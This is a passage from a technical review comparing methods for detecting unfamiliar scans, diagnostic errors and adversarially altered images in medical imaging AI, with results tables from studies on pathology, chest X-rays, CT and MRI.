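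They checked whether the order of eight methods was stable by leaving out each of the five clinics in turn and ranking the methods at the missing clinic. TTA came fourth, eighth, seventh, second and second, and a single network without TTA ranked above it every time. The ranks don't show how large the gaps were. They are also based on the confidence of the average prediction, which did better than the variance elsewhere in the study. Still, the results give little reason to expect that extra views will help at an untested hospital.

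Averaging views also made the probabilities less well calibrated on the new makes of scanner. The expected calibration error rose from 0.016 at the familiar clinics to 0.058 at the new ones with TTA, and from 0.018 to 0.038 with a single network.

### A new scanner may do no harm

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' network correctly classified 91.4% of the Dutch patches and 91.8% of the Swedish ones. A detector that flagged every Swedish patch and no Dutch ones would have detected the shift perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. It would have been useless to a pathologist in Sweden, because about 92% of its alarms would have been for correct predictions and it could not have distinguished them from the 8% that were wrong.

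The network also did much worse on some patients from the same hospital. Most breast cancers are ductal carcinomas, which start in the milk ducts, and roughly 10% are lobular carcinomas, which are harder to spot under a microscope. The network classified 93.9% of patches correctly in a ductal test set but only 82.3% in a lobular one, although both sets used the same healthy patches. The best TTA score was also worse at finding errors in the lobular set, with an AUROC of 0.669 compared with 0.842 in the ductal set. Softmax from one network scored 0.663 and 0.829. The dangerous shift here was in the patients, and flagging the Swedish scanner would not have distinguished the two groups.

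Detecting a harmless shift can still be worthwhile, because nobody knows it is harmless without checking. An alarm on every scan from a new machine gives the hospital a reason to label a few hundred of them. If the classifier works on those scans, the developer can use scans from that machine to set a new threshold, which will bring the alarms back to the chosen rate. After that, the score is useful only if it ranks the errors correctly, and the Swedish and Dutch results are weakest on that measure.

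Software can often identify a new scanner more simply, without running a network, by reading the manufacturer and model that medical image files normally record. An image-based check is more useful when these fields stay the same but the image changes, for example after a software update, a new batch of stain or gradual detector wear. The pathology studies didn't test changes of this kind.

### Unfamiliar lung nodules

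Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, compared uncertainty methods for segmentation and reported shift detection and error detection separately. Their medical task was to outline lung nodules in CT crops of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels, using nodules that four people had annotated. They created one shift by training a network on textured nodules and including untextured ones in the test, and another by training a network on benign nodules and including malignant ones in the test. For error detection, they counted a segmentation as poor if it had a low Dice coefficient with the annotators' outlines.

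Both shifts are closer to a change of patients, such as might occur when a classifier moves from a screening programme to a cancer centre, and neither is a change of hospital or scanner. Across these tests and a further set of street scenes, Kahl and colleagues found that ensembles were the most dependable method and that TTA was often an alternative that needed less computation. This conclusion favours TTA more than the pathology results do, but it also covers tasks such as calibration and choosing which images to label next, so it does not specifically support using TTA to detect a shift.

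Kahl and colleagues also investigated whether TTA measures ambiguity in the image or gaps in the model's training. They point out that earlier papers had claimed one or the other without testing the claim. They proposed testing for ambiguity by checking whether a score is high where the four annotators disagreed, and for gaps in training by checking whether it is higher on the shifted nodules than on familiar ones. Scores that are supposed to separate the two did so on simulated shapes but not reliably on real images.

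### Ordinary films disagree too

Even the best chest X-ray models are sensitive to changes in films from a familiar source. Dong and colleagues' competition asked teams to recognise 30 findings. The training set had 142,928 films from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and the test set had 1,400 films from a part of PadChest that radiologists had reviewed. The main measure was mean average precision, which is 1 if, for every finding, the films with it all rank above the films without it. When the organisers perturbed the images, the best score fell by about a tenth, from 0.5854 to 0.5292.

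A consistency score falls only when the predictions change. Some disagreement is normal on ordinary scans, so it doesn't show by itself that a scan is unfamiliar. Disagreement is more likely when the model checks for many findings. If a mild alteration has a 1% chance of changing the answer for each of the 30 findings, and the findings behave independently, a developer who flags every scan with a changed answer would flag 26% of the hospital's normal scans.

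The threshold has to allow for this background level of changed answers on familiar films, which makes a new hospital harder to detect. If augmentation changes the model's answer on a quarter of familiar films and a third of the new hospital's films, the two groups overlap almost completely.

### Ranking models is easier than judging one scan

The most encouraging results with data from a new source concern a different task. Talks and colleagues used consistency to choose among several existing segmentation models when a laboratory has a new set of images and no labels for it. Their method treats each model as a black box:

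1. Run the model on every new image, and again on altered copies, for example with added noise.
2. Take the pixels that either prediction marks as part of the structure, and compute the share of them on which the two predictions agree.
3. Average this share over the altered copies of each image.
4. Take the median over all the images as the model's score, and rank the models by it.

The second step leaves out the background, which would otherwise dominate the score in mostly empty images. In images with many separate cells, the numbers a model gives to individual cells are arbitrary, so the method instead checks whether pairs of pixels in the same cell in the first prediction are also in the same cell in the second.

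Talks and colleagues tested the method on images of nuclei, cells and mitochondria from light and electron microscopes. Consistency mostly correlated well with true accuracy, except where the noise was too weak. They also ranked the entries in a public competition on cone-beam CT, a type of scan dentists use, and their ranking matched the one the organisers had computed from the hidden labels. The method worked for models trained with and without augmentation, so the ranking held even when a model had learned to ignore some alterations.

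The results are good on these real changes of data source, but they don't show that the same score can pick out a bad scan. The median is meant to be insensitive to individual failures. If a model gets a consistency of 0.9 on 51 images and zero on the other 50, its median is still 0.9.

Differences between images also cancel out when ranking models, because every model gets the same images, but they still affect comparisons between scans. Suppose an alteration shifts a predicted outline one pixel sideways. For a square lesion of 10 × 10 pixels, the original and shifted outlines share 90 of the 110 pixels they cover together, which gives a consistency of 0.82. For an organ of 100 × 100 pixels, they share 9,900 of 10,100, and the consistency is 0.98. A detector with a threshold of 0.9 would flag the lesion and pass the organ, although the model was equally steady on both.

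A check can also detect a difference across many scans that it can barely detect in one. If it flags 5% of scans from the old scanner and 10% from a new one, its AUROC for telling the two scanners apart is 0.525 by the formula for a yes-or-no check, so a flag on a single scan is very weak evidence of which scanner produced it. But among 200 scans from the new scanner, the hospital would get about 20 flags instead of the expected 10. If the flag rate were still 5%, that many flags would occur less than 1% of the time.

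A weak disagreement score could therefore still work as a monitor for a whole department if someone reviewed the alarm rate each week. Staff would then have to find out whether the machine, the patients or the software had changed, and label some scans to check whether the diagnoses had become less accurate. They would need those labels even if the score ranked models well, because the most consistent of five models may still be too inaccurate to use.

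## Does the same check catch adversarially altered scans?

Unlike the accidental changes caused by a different scanner, adversarial changes are deliberate. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) mentions insurance fraud as a possible motive. Researchers have tested detectors on both unfamiliar and attacked medical images, for example in *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), but a score that works on one kind may fail on the other. Disagreement between augmented views rarely beat plain confidence on unfamiliar images, but it does much better on attacked images.

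### Why a tiny change can fool a network

An attacker usually limits how much any pixel's brightness may change, then looks for the alteration within that limit that most increases the network's error. Papers often give the limit in steps of 1/255, because ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels. With a limit of 2/255, no pixel becomes more than two levels lighter or darker.

Such small changes work because their effects add up. As a simplified example, suppose a network computes its logit margin by multiplying each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 scan by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Moving every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the margin reduces it by 50,176 × 0.01 / 255, or 1.97. That would reverse the prediction for the chest film from the first section, which had a margin of 1.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move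 the margin by only 0.009.

An attacker alters a scan specifically to move it across one of the network's decision boundaries, whereas an unfamiliar scan may fall anywhere relative to them. The attacker can also keep altering the scan after the label changes, until the network gives the wrong label a high probability. The attacked scan then has a higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) than an ordinary scan, so it is ranked as more reliable.

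However, this confidence depends on thousands of tiny changes matching the network's weights. If the network in the example had also learned from mirrored scans, it would still recognise the organ in a mirror image, but the attacker's pattern would no longer match the weights, and most of the 1.97 would disappear. Blurring would also weaken the pattern, because neighbouring pixels that had changed in opposite directions would partly cancel. An augmented view can therefore restore the original diagnosis, and the attack can be detected because this diagnosis differs from the one for the altered scan.

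Medical classifiers seem especially easy to attack. Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 224 × 224 pixel images to recognise diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma. With a limit of 1/255 per pixel, the PGD attack reduced accuracy from 91% to zero on retinal photographs, from 94% to zero on chest X-rays and from 88% to 0.4% on skin photographs. A limit of 0.3/255 reduced accuracy on the chest X-rays to 0.6%, although rounding the pixels back to 256 levels would probably erase a change that small. Ma and colleagues mainly blame the use of very large networks for simple tasks, which they say makes the error rise steeply with small changes to an image. The chest network was also a poor classifier before the attack. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was only 0.61, so its 94% accuracy probably came mostly from X-rays without the condition.

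### Early detectors

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, presented one of the earliest checks of this kind. They simplified the image, ran the classifier again and flagged the image if the two predictions differed by more than a threshold. One of their "squeezers" smooths the image. The other reduces the number of brightness levels. For a pixel x between 0 and 1 and a depth of b bits, it computes

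x′ = round(x (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Rounding each pixel to three bits leaves only eight levels. Values of 0.52 and 0.55 both become 0.571, so an attacker gains nothing by changing one to the other. Rounding doesn't erase every change, since 0.49 becomes 0.429 while 0.51 becomes 0.571.

A combination of squeezers caught 98% of attacked images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while wrongly flagging about 5% of unaltered images. None of the eleven attacks tested was designed to evade the detector. Squeezing may be riskier on scans than on photographs. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the informative part of a medical image often covers only a few pixels, so processing that removes an attack may also remove signs of disease.

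Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, used ordinary alterations such as mirroring, an idea that also appears in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018). They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction p for the original and the prediction q for the altered image:

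D(p‖q) = Σc p_c ln(p_c / q_c)

The divergence is zero when two predictions are identical. The divergence between the predictions for the original and the first augmented view would be 0.002 for scan A and 0.96 for scan B.

The mirror test's divergence score distinguished 5,000 ImageNet photographs from versions altered with the CW attack, with an AUROC close to 1. Bahat and colleagues then made the attack aim for a more confident wrong answer. This barely increased the changes to the pixels but made MSP and a dropout-based detector much worse, while the mirror test's AUROC stayed close to 1. The score was less good at finding the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so for those they trained a small extra network on the logits from several views.

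The classifier had trained on mirrored photographs, but Bahat and colleagues argue that this does not undermine the check, because such training teaches a network to label each version correctly without requiring its outputs for the two versions to match. They compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, only one of which had trained on mirrored images, and found no meaningful difference in how well the check rejected errors. This is encouraging for medical classifiers, which often train on the same alterations that a developer would use for the check.

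Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) used more elaborate alterations in *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*. Their software converts an image into an image generator's internal code, shifts the code along one "style" direction, and has the generator redraw the image. This can change a person's smile or the thickness of a handwritten digit without changing who the person is or which digit it is. The software flags the image if the classifier's answers for the redrawn copies are inconsistent with its answer for the original. It detected 90% to 100% of attacked images, with few false alarms, on three non-medical collections, one of which contained faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels. A hospital would need a generator that could change the look of a scan without adding or removing a lesion, and it would have to verify this for every disease the classifier covers.

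A developer cannot safely rely on one augmentation. In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested noise, smoothing, rotation and other augmentations on ImageNet photographs and found that none detected every kind of attack. A small network that combined the scores from nine augmentations did considerably better, but it had to learn from examples of the attacks, which a hospital is unlikely to have.

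### When high confidence is the warning sign

Kalita and Singh compared seven scores on the same attacks. They applied PGD to 500 CIFAR-10 photographs (32 × 32 pixels) in each of 42 runs, using the fourteen networks from their OOD tests. The AUROCs measure how well each score separated attacked images from clean ones.

| Score | Limit of 2/255 | Limit of 4/255 | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
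| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Consistency score, all six augmentations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would beat MSP and the logit margin here, and it did in every run at every limit. It was also far better at finding wrong predictions in a mixture of clean and attacked images. At the smallest limit, its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.32 for MSP.

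The MSP figures are below 0.5 because the attacked images usually got higher confidence than the clean ones. At the largest limit, a detector that flagged the most confident images would have had an AUROC of 0.977, higher than any score in the table. But it would make no sense to flag those images in ordinary use, because the most confident predictions on clean scans are usually the most accurate.

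The consistency score did worse as the attacks grew stronger. A larger change can push an image further past the decision boundary, making mild augmentations less likely to restore the original label. The Mahalanobis distance did better over the same range, presumably because stronger attacks also push the embedding further from the training data. Embedding drift did best at all three limits. It can reflect an augmentation's effect on the attack even if the predicted label stays the same.

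The scores ranked quite differently on unfamiliar images. On house numbers, embedding drift did much worse than MSP, and consistency under noise alone did best, although it was one of the worst scores on attacked images. Similarly, in CADet, agreement between views fell sharply under attack but hardly changed for unseen classes.

The redundancy condition explains much of this. An attacker alters an image so that it produces the logits of a confident, ordinary prediction without the evidence that normally produces them, and blurring or compressing the image can expose this mismatch. An unfamiliar photograph has no manipulated logits, so the model's low confidence is often already a fair warning, and slight blurring doesn't change what the photograph shows. A hospital concerned about both altered and unfamiliar images would therefore need at least two scores. If each had a false-alarm rate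 of 5%, the two together could flag up to 10% of normal scans.

An attacker who allows for the detector can evade it, although in Kalita and Singh's tests this made most of the attacks fail.

### Attacked scans in the embedding

Ma and colleagues also got their best results on medical images by using embeddings. They applied four standard attacks to correctly classified scans, trained detectors on some of the normal and attacked images, and tested them on others. One detector used kernel density, which measures how closely training images of the same class surround an embedding. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 for every attack on retinal, chest and skin images. A detector trained directly on the embeddings scored at least 0.98. A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which compares an embedding's distances to its nearest neighbours, was less reliable, with AUROCs of 0.78 on chest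 images and 0.65 on skin images under the FGSM attack.

The same kinds of detector often score below 0.80 against some attacks on natural images. Ma and colleagues found that an attack on a photograph of a cat moved the network's attention only from the cat's ear to its face, while attacks on scans moved it from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. This shift gave the attacked scans clearly abnormal embeddings, although they looked normal to a person.

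These detectors need only one pass of the unaltered image, so the results don't directly measure disagreement between views. The detectors also depend on examples of attacked scans. To check whether this limits them, Ma and colleagues trained a detector on one attack and tested it on the other three, with an AUROC of 1.00 each time. But they made the training and test attacks from the same underlying scans, so the detector had been trained on every clean image in the test. The main experiment used separate images, though only 107 of the skin photographs were available for testing.

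Embedding drift plausibly works well on attacked scans too, given how far the attacks moved the embeddings. This is a guess, because an embedding can lie far from the training data and still be stable under augmentation.

### Adding noise to radiology images

The most direct medical test of a prediction-based check comes from Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained three types of network on each of three public collections: 5,856 chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, 7,023 brain MRI images with and without tumours, and 3,200 retinal photographs, which they divided into healthy and diseased. They then attacked the test images with four standard methods.

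Their detector adds random noise to an image and measures how far the predicted probability of disease moves. It repeats this eight times and takes the median. It flags the image if the change exceeds

θ = 2 · std(t)

where t stands for the changes that the same noise causes in clean images. If those changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 5% of clean images will exceed the threshold. The table shows the results with a noise level of 3% of the brightness range, averaged over the four attacks. Each cell gives the share of attacked images detected, then the share of clean images flagged by mistake.

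| Network | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1%, 2.5% | 97.9%, 2.2% | 93.0%, 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3%, 3.7% | 98.1%, 1.8% | 93.7%, 4.4% |
| Vision transformer | 92.2%, 4.0% | 94.1%, 2.2% | 89.0%, 2.3% |

Overall, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks and flagged 3.0% of clean images. The abstract's figure of "up to 99.8%" matches the best result, which was for one attack on one network for brain MRI. At the 3.0% false alarm rate, a hospital with 1,000 clean scans a day would get about 30 false alarms daily.

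These averages leave out images that the network had already misclassified and attacks that failed to change the prediction. With all 624 chest films included, the detection rate for the ResNet fell to 86.1%. That figure somewhat understates the check's usefulness, because a failed attack does no harm and there is little reason to attack a scan the network already misclassifies. A more serious problem is that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used the same attacked test images to compare noise levels and to report their results. The best level ranged from 1% to 5% depending on the network, the images and the attack, and a hospital would have to choose one without knowing which attack to expect.

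The attacks were probably also easier to detect because they stopped as soon as the label changed. Many of the attacked scans may therefore have been only just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can move them back. Kalita and Singh let their attacks continue up to a fixed limit, and their noise-only score did badly, although they also used fainter noise. A scan just past the boundary has a predicted probability near 50%, so the model's confidence alone might have caught many of the same attacks. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not report that comparison, but they found the Mahalanobis distance less accurate than their method on every network.

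Their explanation for why noise works is incomplete. They show that noise at 3% hardly changes the scan but is much stronger than the attacker's pattern. However, adding noise does not remove the pattern. In the simplified network from earlier, the attacker's contribution of 1.97 would remain, and the noise would mostly cancel out. The prediction can return to the original label only because real networks do not simply add up pixels, so how well the method works must depend on the shape of each network's decision boundary near the attacked scan.

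Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also cite an "inability to craft an adaptive attack", meaning one designed with the detector in mind, as a strength of their method, but they tested no such attack. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim only that an attack that survives noise is difficult to create. The results are good evidence that noise can expose standard attacks on three kinds of medical image, but not that it would stop someone who knew about the check.

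### Using an attack to find unfamiliar images

A developer can also use small adversarial changes to test whether an image is familiar. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call their method PRO, for perturbation-rectified OOD detection. It starts from an existing confidence score g, such as MSP, and looks for the lowest value that the score takes close to the image:

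g*(x) = min g(x + δ)

where δ is any change that moves no pixel by more than a small limit. Checking every possible change would take far too long, so the software takes a few steps in the direction that lowers the score fastest and keeps the lowest value it finds.

If a chest classifier is 95% confident on both a chest film and a knee film, MSP can't separate them. PRO can if the worst small change to each image lowers confidence to 90% on the chest film and 60% on the knee film. Unlike a pure disagreement score, PRO also flags an image like scan C, because confidence that stays at 62.5% still has a low minimum. ODIN, one of the scores in the endoscopy study, instead adjusts the image to raise confidence. Chen and colleagues argue that this tends to create false confidence in OOD images that resemble the training data.

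They expected PRO to work best with an adversarially trained network, one trained to classify attacked images correctly. Such training keeps confidence steady on familiar images but does not include unfamiliar ones. The table shows AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with averages over six OOD datasets, including CIFAR-100. GEN computes a confidence score from several of the softmax probabilities instead of only the largest, and nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an embedding lies from the closest training embeddings.

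| Score | Standard network, CIFAR-100 | Standard network, average | Adversarially trained, CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.872 | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| PRO with MSP | 0.882 | 0.901 | 0.898 | 0.916 |
| GEN | 0.872 | 0.903 | 0.888 | 0.921 |
| PRO with GEN | 0.895 | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.950 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.933 |

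As expected, PRO improved GEN by 0.015 on average with the standard network and by 0.029 with the adversarially trained one. It barely changed the average for MSP, and on handwritten digits it made MSP worse with both networks, reducing the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.910 with the standard one. Nearest-neighbour distance was slightly better than every version of PRO on the standard network and needs no search for the worst change. PRO also needs access to the network's internal calculations, so a hospital could not use it with software that returns only a probability.

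These tests used 32 × 32 pixel photographs, and Ma and colleagues' results suggest that PRO could have trouble with scans. PRO relies on the model staying confident about familiar images under small adversarial changes. But in Ma and colleagues' study, changes of 0.3/255 reversed the diagnosis of almost every chest film, and a two-class network's confidence has to pass through about 50% when its label changes. If PRO allowed changes that large, it could give nearly every ordinary chest film the lowest possible score, so a knee film could not score lower. A much smaller limit on the changes or an adversarially trained classifier might avoid this, and a developer could check by measuring how far confidence falls on the hospital's own familiar scans.

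## How does it compare with other detectors, and what does it take to run?

A hospital may also be unable to use detectors other than PRO with purchased software. Most detectors need more than the software's output for one scan, such as the embeddings, the training images or a second trained network. Augmentation disagreement only requires running the software again, which takes extra computing time.

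| Method | What it needs | Network runs per scan | Where it has worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP or logit margin | Probabilities or logits | 1 | Wrong predictions on familiar kinds of scan |
| Energy | Logits | 1 | New kinds of object in natural images |
| Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance | Embeddings of the new scan and the training scans | 1 | Unfamiliar scans, especially if their acquisition also differs |
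| Ensemble disagreement | Several separately trained networks | One per network | Badly segmented scans |
| Detector trained with outliers | Example OOD scans, and usually embeddings | 1 | OOD scans similar to the examples |
| Augmentation disagreement | Outputs for altered copies | K + 1 | Adversarial inputs, and noise of a known kind |

In-distribution voting, the most accurate method in the knee study, is an example of training with outliers, although it retrains the classifier itself.

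### Twenty-four detectors on medical images

OpenMIBOOD (Gutbrod and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 detectors that work with an already trained classifier. Its 14 datasets are split into three groups, each with its own classifier. The groups cover 50 × 50 pixel crops of cells from tumour slides, frames of surgical video, and three-dimensional brain MRI.

None of the 24 detectors compares a model's outputs across augmented copies of an image, though dropout and ODIN come closest. The table shows averages over the near-OOD datasets. The last column is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

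| Detector | Information used | AUROC | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | Embeddings | 0.961 | 12% |
| ViM | Embedding and logits | 0.807 | 49% |
| Residual | Embedding | 0.798 | 50% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | Embedding | 0.786 | 51% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Embedding | 0.716 | 63% |
| ODIN | Logits | 0.542 | 87% |
| MSP | Probabilities | 0.532 | 92% |
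| Dropout | Probabilities | 0.530 | 92% |
| Energy | Logits | 0.488 | 92% |

Residual measures how far an embedding extends in directions in which the training images hardly vary, and ViM adds energy to it.

The leading method learns how much weight to give each layer from examples of both familiar and OOD images, which a hospital may not have. It also relies heavily on differences in how images were acquired. It separated the original tumour cells almost perfectly from cells of another species that came from a different scanner and institution. It did much worse on a different human tumour type from the same scanner and institution as the original cells. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to its use of the network's early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and colours.

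The ranking differed from that on ImageNet, where scores based on probabilities or logits did better. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so their embeddings form tighter groups and an unfamiliar image stands out more. The standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 in the tumour and surgical images and 0.23 in ImageNet. They offer this explanation as a starting point for research and don't claim to have established the cause.

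Kalita and Singh's consistency score nearly matched MSP on CIFAR-100. But MSP performs close to chance on OpenMIBOOD's near-OOD images, so a consistency score could easily beat it there and still be far behind ViM.

### The choice of layer

Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance vary widely in quality. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays without pacemakers, tubes or other devices. They then tested whether detectors flagged X-rays showing a pacemaker. In a second test, they trained on men's X-rays and treated women's X-rays as out-of-distribution.

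| Detector | Unseen pacemakers, AUROC | Unseen sex, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.597 | 0.583 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis distance, best layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

The Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than MSP when measured at the last hidden layer, where researchers commonly apply it. It did much better at the best layer, but that layer differed between the two tests, and a developer could not identify it without examples of the shift. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore propose using separate detectors at four depths and flagging a film if any of them raises an alarm. With thresholds tuned on both shifts, this gave a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 68% for one combined score. They describe the result as an upper limit, because a hospital would not have examples of the shifts in advance.

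Detectors built on vision-language models, which compare images with written descriptions, also perform better on some kinds of shift than on others. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues found that one setting for a chest X-ray task scored 0.80 at detecting CT scans but only 0.13 at detecting everyday photographs.

### When familiar scans should change more

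MECAM, described by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps*, also compares the embeddings of an image and an altered copy, but it treats a small change as a sign that the image is out-of-distribution. The network produces a map of the regions that support its prediction. MECAM then darkens those regions, runs the network again and measures the average squared difference between the two embeddings.

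For a familiar skin photograph, the map should cover the lesion, so hiding that area removes the evidence and changes the embedding a lot. A chest X-ray given to the same network has no skin lesion for the map to cover, so hiding the mapped area should change the embedding less. With augmentation disagreement, unfamiliar images are the ones expected to change more, so a developer who combined the two kinds of alteration in a single score could cancel out the signal.

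Using a ResNet-18 trained on skin photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, MECAM detected chest X-rays, head CT scans and everyday photographs with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.996, compared with 0.68 to 0.93 for MSP. These images are easy to tell apart from skin photographs, and the study did not test an unseen skin disease. MECAM also needs a specially trained network, so it would not work with purchased software.

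### Catching mistakes

Detectors based on embeddings clearly lead at detecting unfamiliar scans on OpenMIBOOD, but not at detecting wrong diagnoses. In 2022, Bernhardt et al. compared nine scores, including two based on embeddings as well as dropout and ensembles, and found that no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence. Their images ranged from 28 × 28 to 512 × 512 pixels. None of the nine scores used augmentation, but five increased the running time.

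That comparison covered familiar kinds of image, but Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, also tested images with artificial damage, images from new clinics and unseen variants of disease. A silent failure is a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. They rejected the least confident predictions one by one, measured the error rate on the remaining predictions each time, and averaged the rates.

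Suppose a classifier makes four predictions and one is wrong. If the wrong one is the least confident, the error rate is 25% on all four and zero once it is rejected, so the average over the four steps is 6%. If the wrong one is the most confident, the error rates are 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, and the average is 52%. The measure also rises if the classifier makes more mistakes.

The table gives this average as a percentage, and lower is better. "Dropout average" is the top probability after averaging several dropout passes. ConfidNet is an extra network that estimates the probability of the correct class, and "learned confidence" comes from a classifier trained to rate its own predictions.

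| Score | Chest X-rays, familiar sources | Chest X-rays, new source | Skin, unseen lesion types | Lung nodules, familiar | Lung nodules, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 15.3 | 23.1 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Dropout average | 14.9 | 22.1 | 49.3 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 22.8 | 51.1 | 5.8 | 15.7 |
| Learned confidence | 14.7 | 23.5 | 45.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 |

No score reliably prevented silent failures. The dropout average was the best overall, but only slightly better than MSP. Learned confidence did best on the unseen skin lesions and worst on the unseen nodules. It beat every other score at one skin clinic but fell behind at another. Bungert and colleagues did not test augmentation, but their dropout result resembles Kalita and Singh's finding that averaging several outputs can help where measuring their disagreement does not.

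### Segmentation

Disagreement has a stronger record in segmentation when it is measured between separately trained networks. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared methods on five public collections of three-dimensional scans, with realistic changes between training and test data. The average Dice coefficient between the masks of each pair of networks consistently did best. The same score can be computed from masks of augmented views, but this result doesn't show that it would do as well.

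Zenk and colleagues argue that rank correlations and AUROCs can hide important mistakes in segmentation. Suppose four masks have errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, where 1 is worst. Ranking the first two in the wrong order is more harmful than doing so with the last two, because it makes a poor mask look like the best one, but a rank correlation penalises both mistakes equally. Zenk and colleagues therefore measured the error that remains after rejection, as Bungert and colleagues did.

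Distance-based detectors take less compute, but their advantage varies. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested models that outline the liver. They called a scan OOD if the model segmented it badly, usually meaning a Dice coefficient below 0.95, so their AUROCs measure what this report calls failure detection.

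| Model and test scans | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-based, 27 MRI scans | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Transformer-based, 352 MRI scans | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| nnU-Net, 352 MRI scans | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| nnU-Net, 248 CT scans | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The distances scored highest on the larger MRI set, and MSP scored highest on the other two sets. But some of the groups were very small. The nnU-Net, a widely used convolutional model, segmented only three of the 352 MRI scans well enough for them to count as familiar, so its AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.98 depend on those three. The table shows each method at the setting that gave its highest AUROC.

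A detector trained with outliers did better in a test on lung cancer CT. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes a detector that starts from the regions the model has outlined as tumour. It cuts out four blocks of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels around these regions, extracts features from five stages of the network, and passes them to a random forest, which averages the votes of 1,000 decision trees. The forest is trained on lung cancer scans and example OOD scans, and 20 OOD scans can be enough.

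Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of OOD scans accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of lung cancer scans. In the "unseen type" column, the forest trained without examples from that row.

| OOD scans | Random forest | Random forest, unseen type | Mahalanobis distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clots in the lung | 0.958, 15% | 0.912, 26% | 0.873, 45% | 0.886, 38% |
| Chest CT, no COVID-19 | 0.933, 26% | 0.910, 43% | 0.845, 59% | 0.866, 49% |
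| Kidney cancer | 1.00, 0.1% | 0.998, 0.7% | 0.992, 3% | 0.957, 23% |
| Healthy abdomen | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 0.2% | 0.992, 3% | 0.946, 34% |

The forest's lead shrinks on types of OOD scan absent from its training data. For the two kinds of chest scan, its AUROC was then only about 0.02 higher than that of the largest logit, which needs no outliers for training. Each OOD group also came from a different public collection than the lung cancer scans, so the forest may have learned differences between collections as well as between diseases. It would still suit a hospital that expects a particular error, such as abdominal scans being sent to its lung software.

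### The cost of extra runs

With Kalita and Singh's six augmentations, the model runs seven times per scan, including once on the original. Using all 18 CT views in Le and colleagues' library would take 19 runs. If one run takes 0.2 seconds, seven take 1.4 seconds, which would hardly delay a radiologist. If a large segmentation takes two minutes, seven runs take 14 minutes. A graphics processor can reduce the delay by handling several small images at once, but altering each image also takes time, as does realigning each mask with the original image in segmentation.

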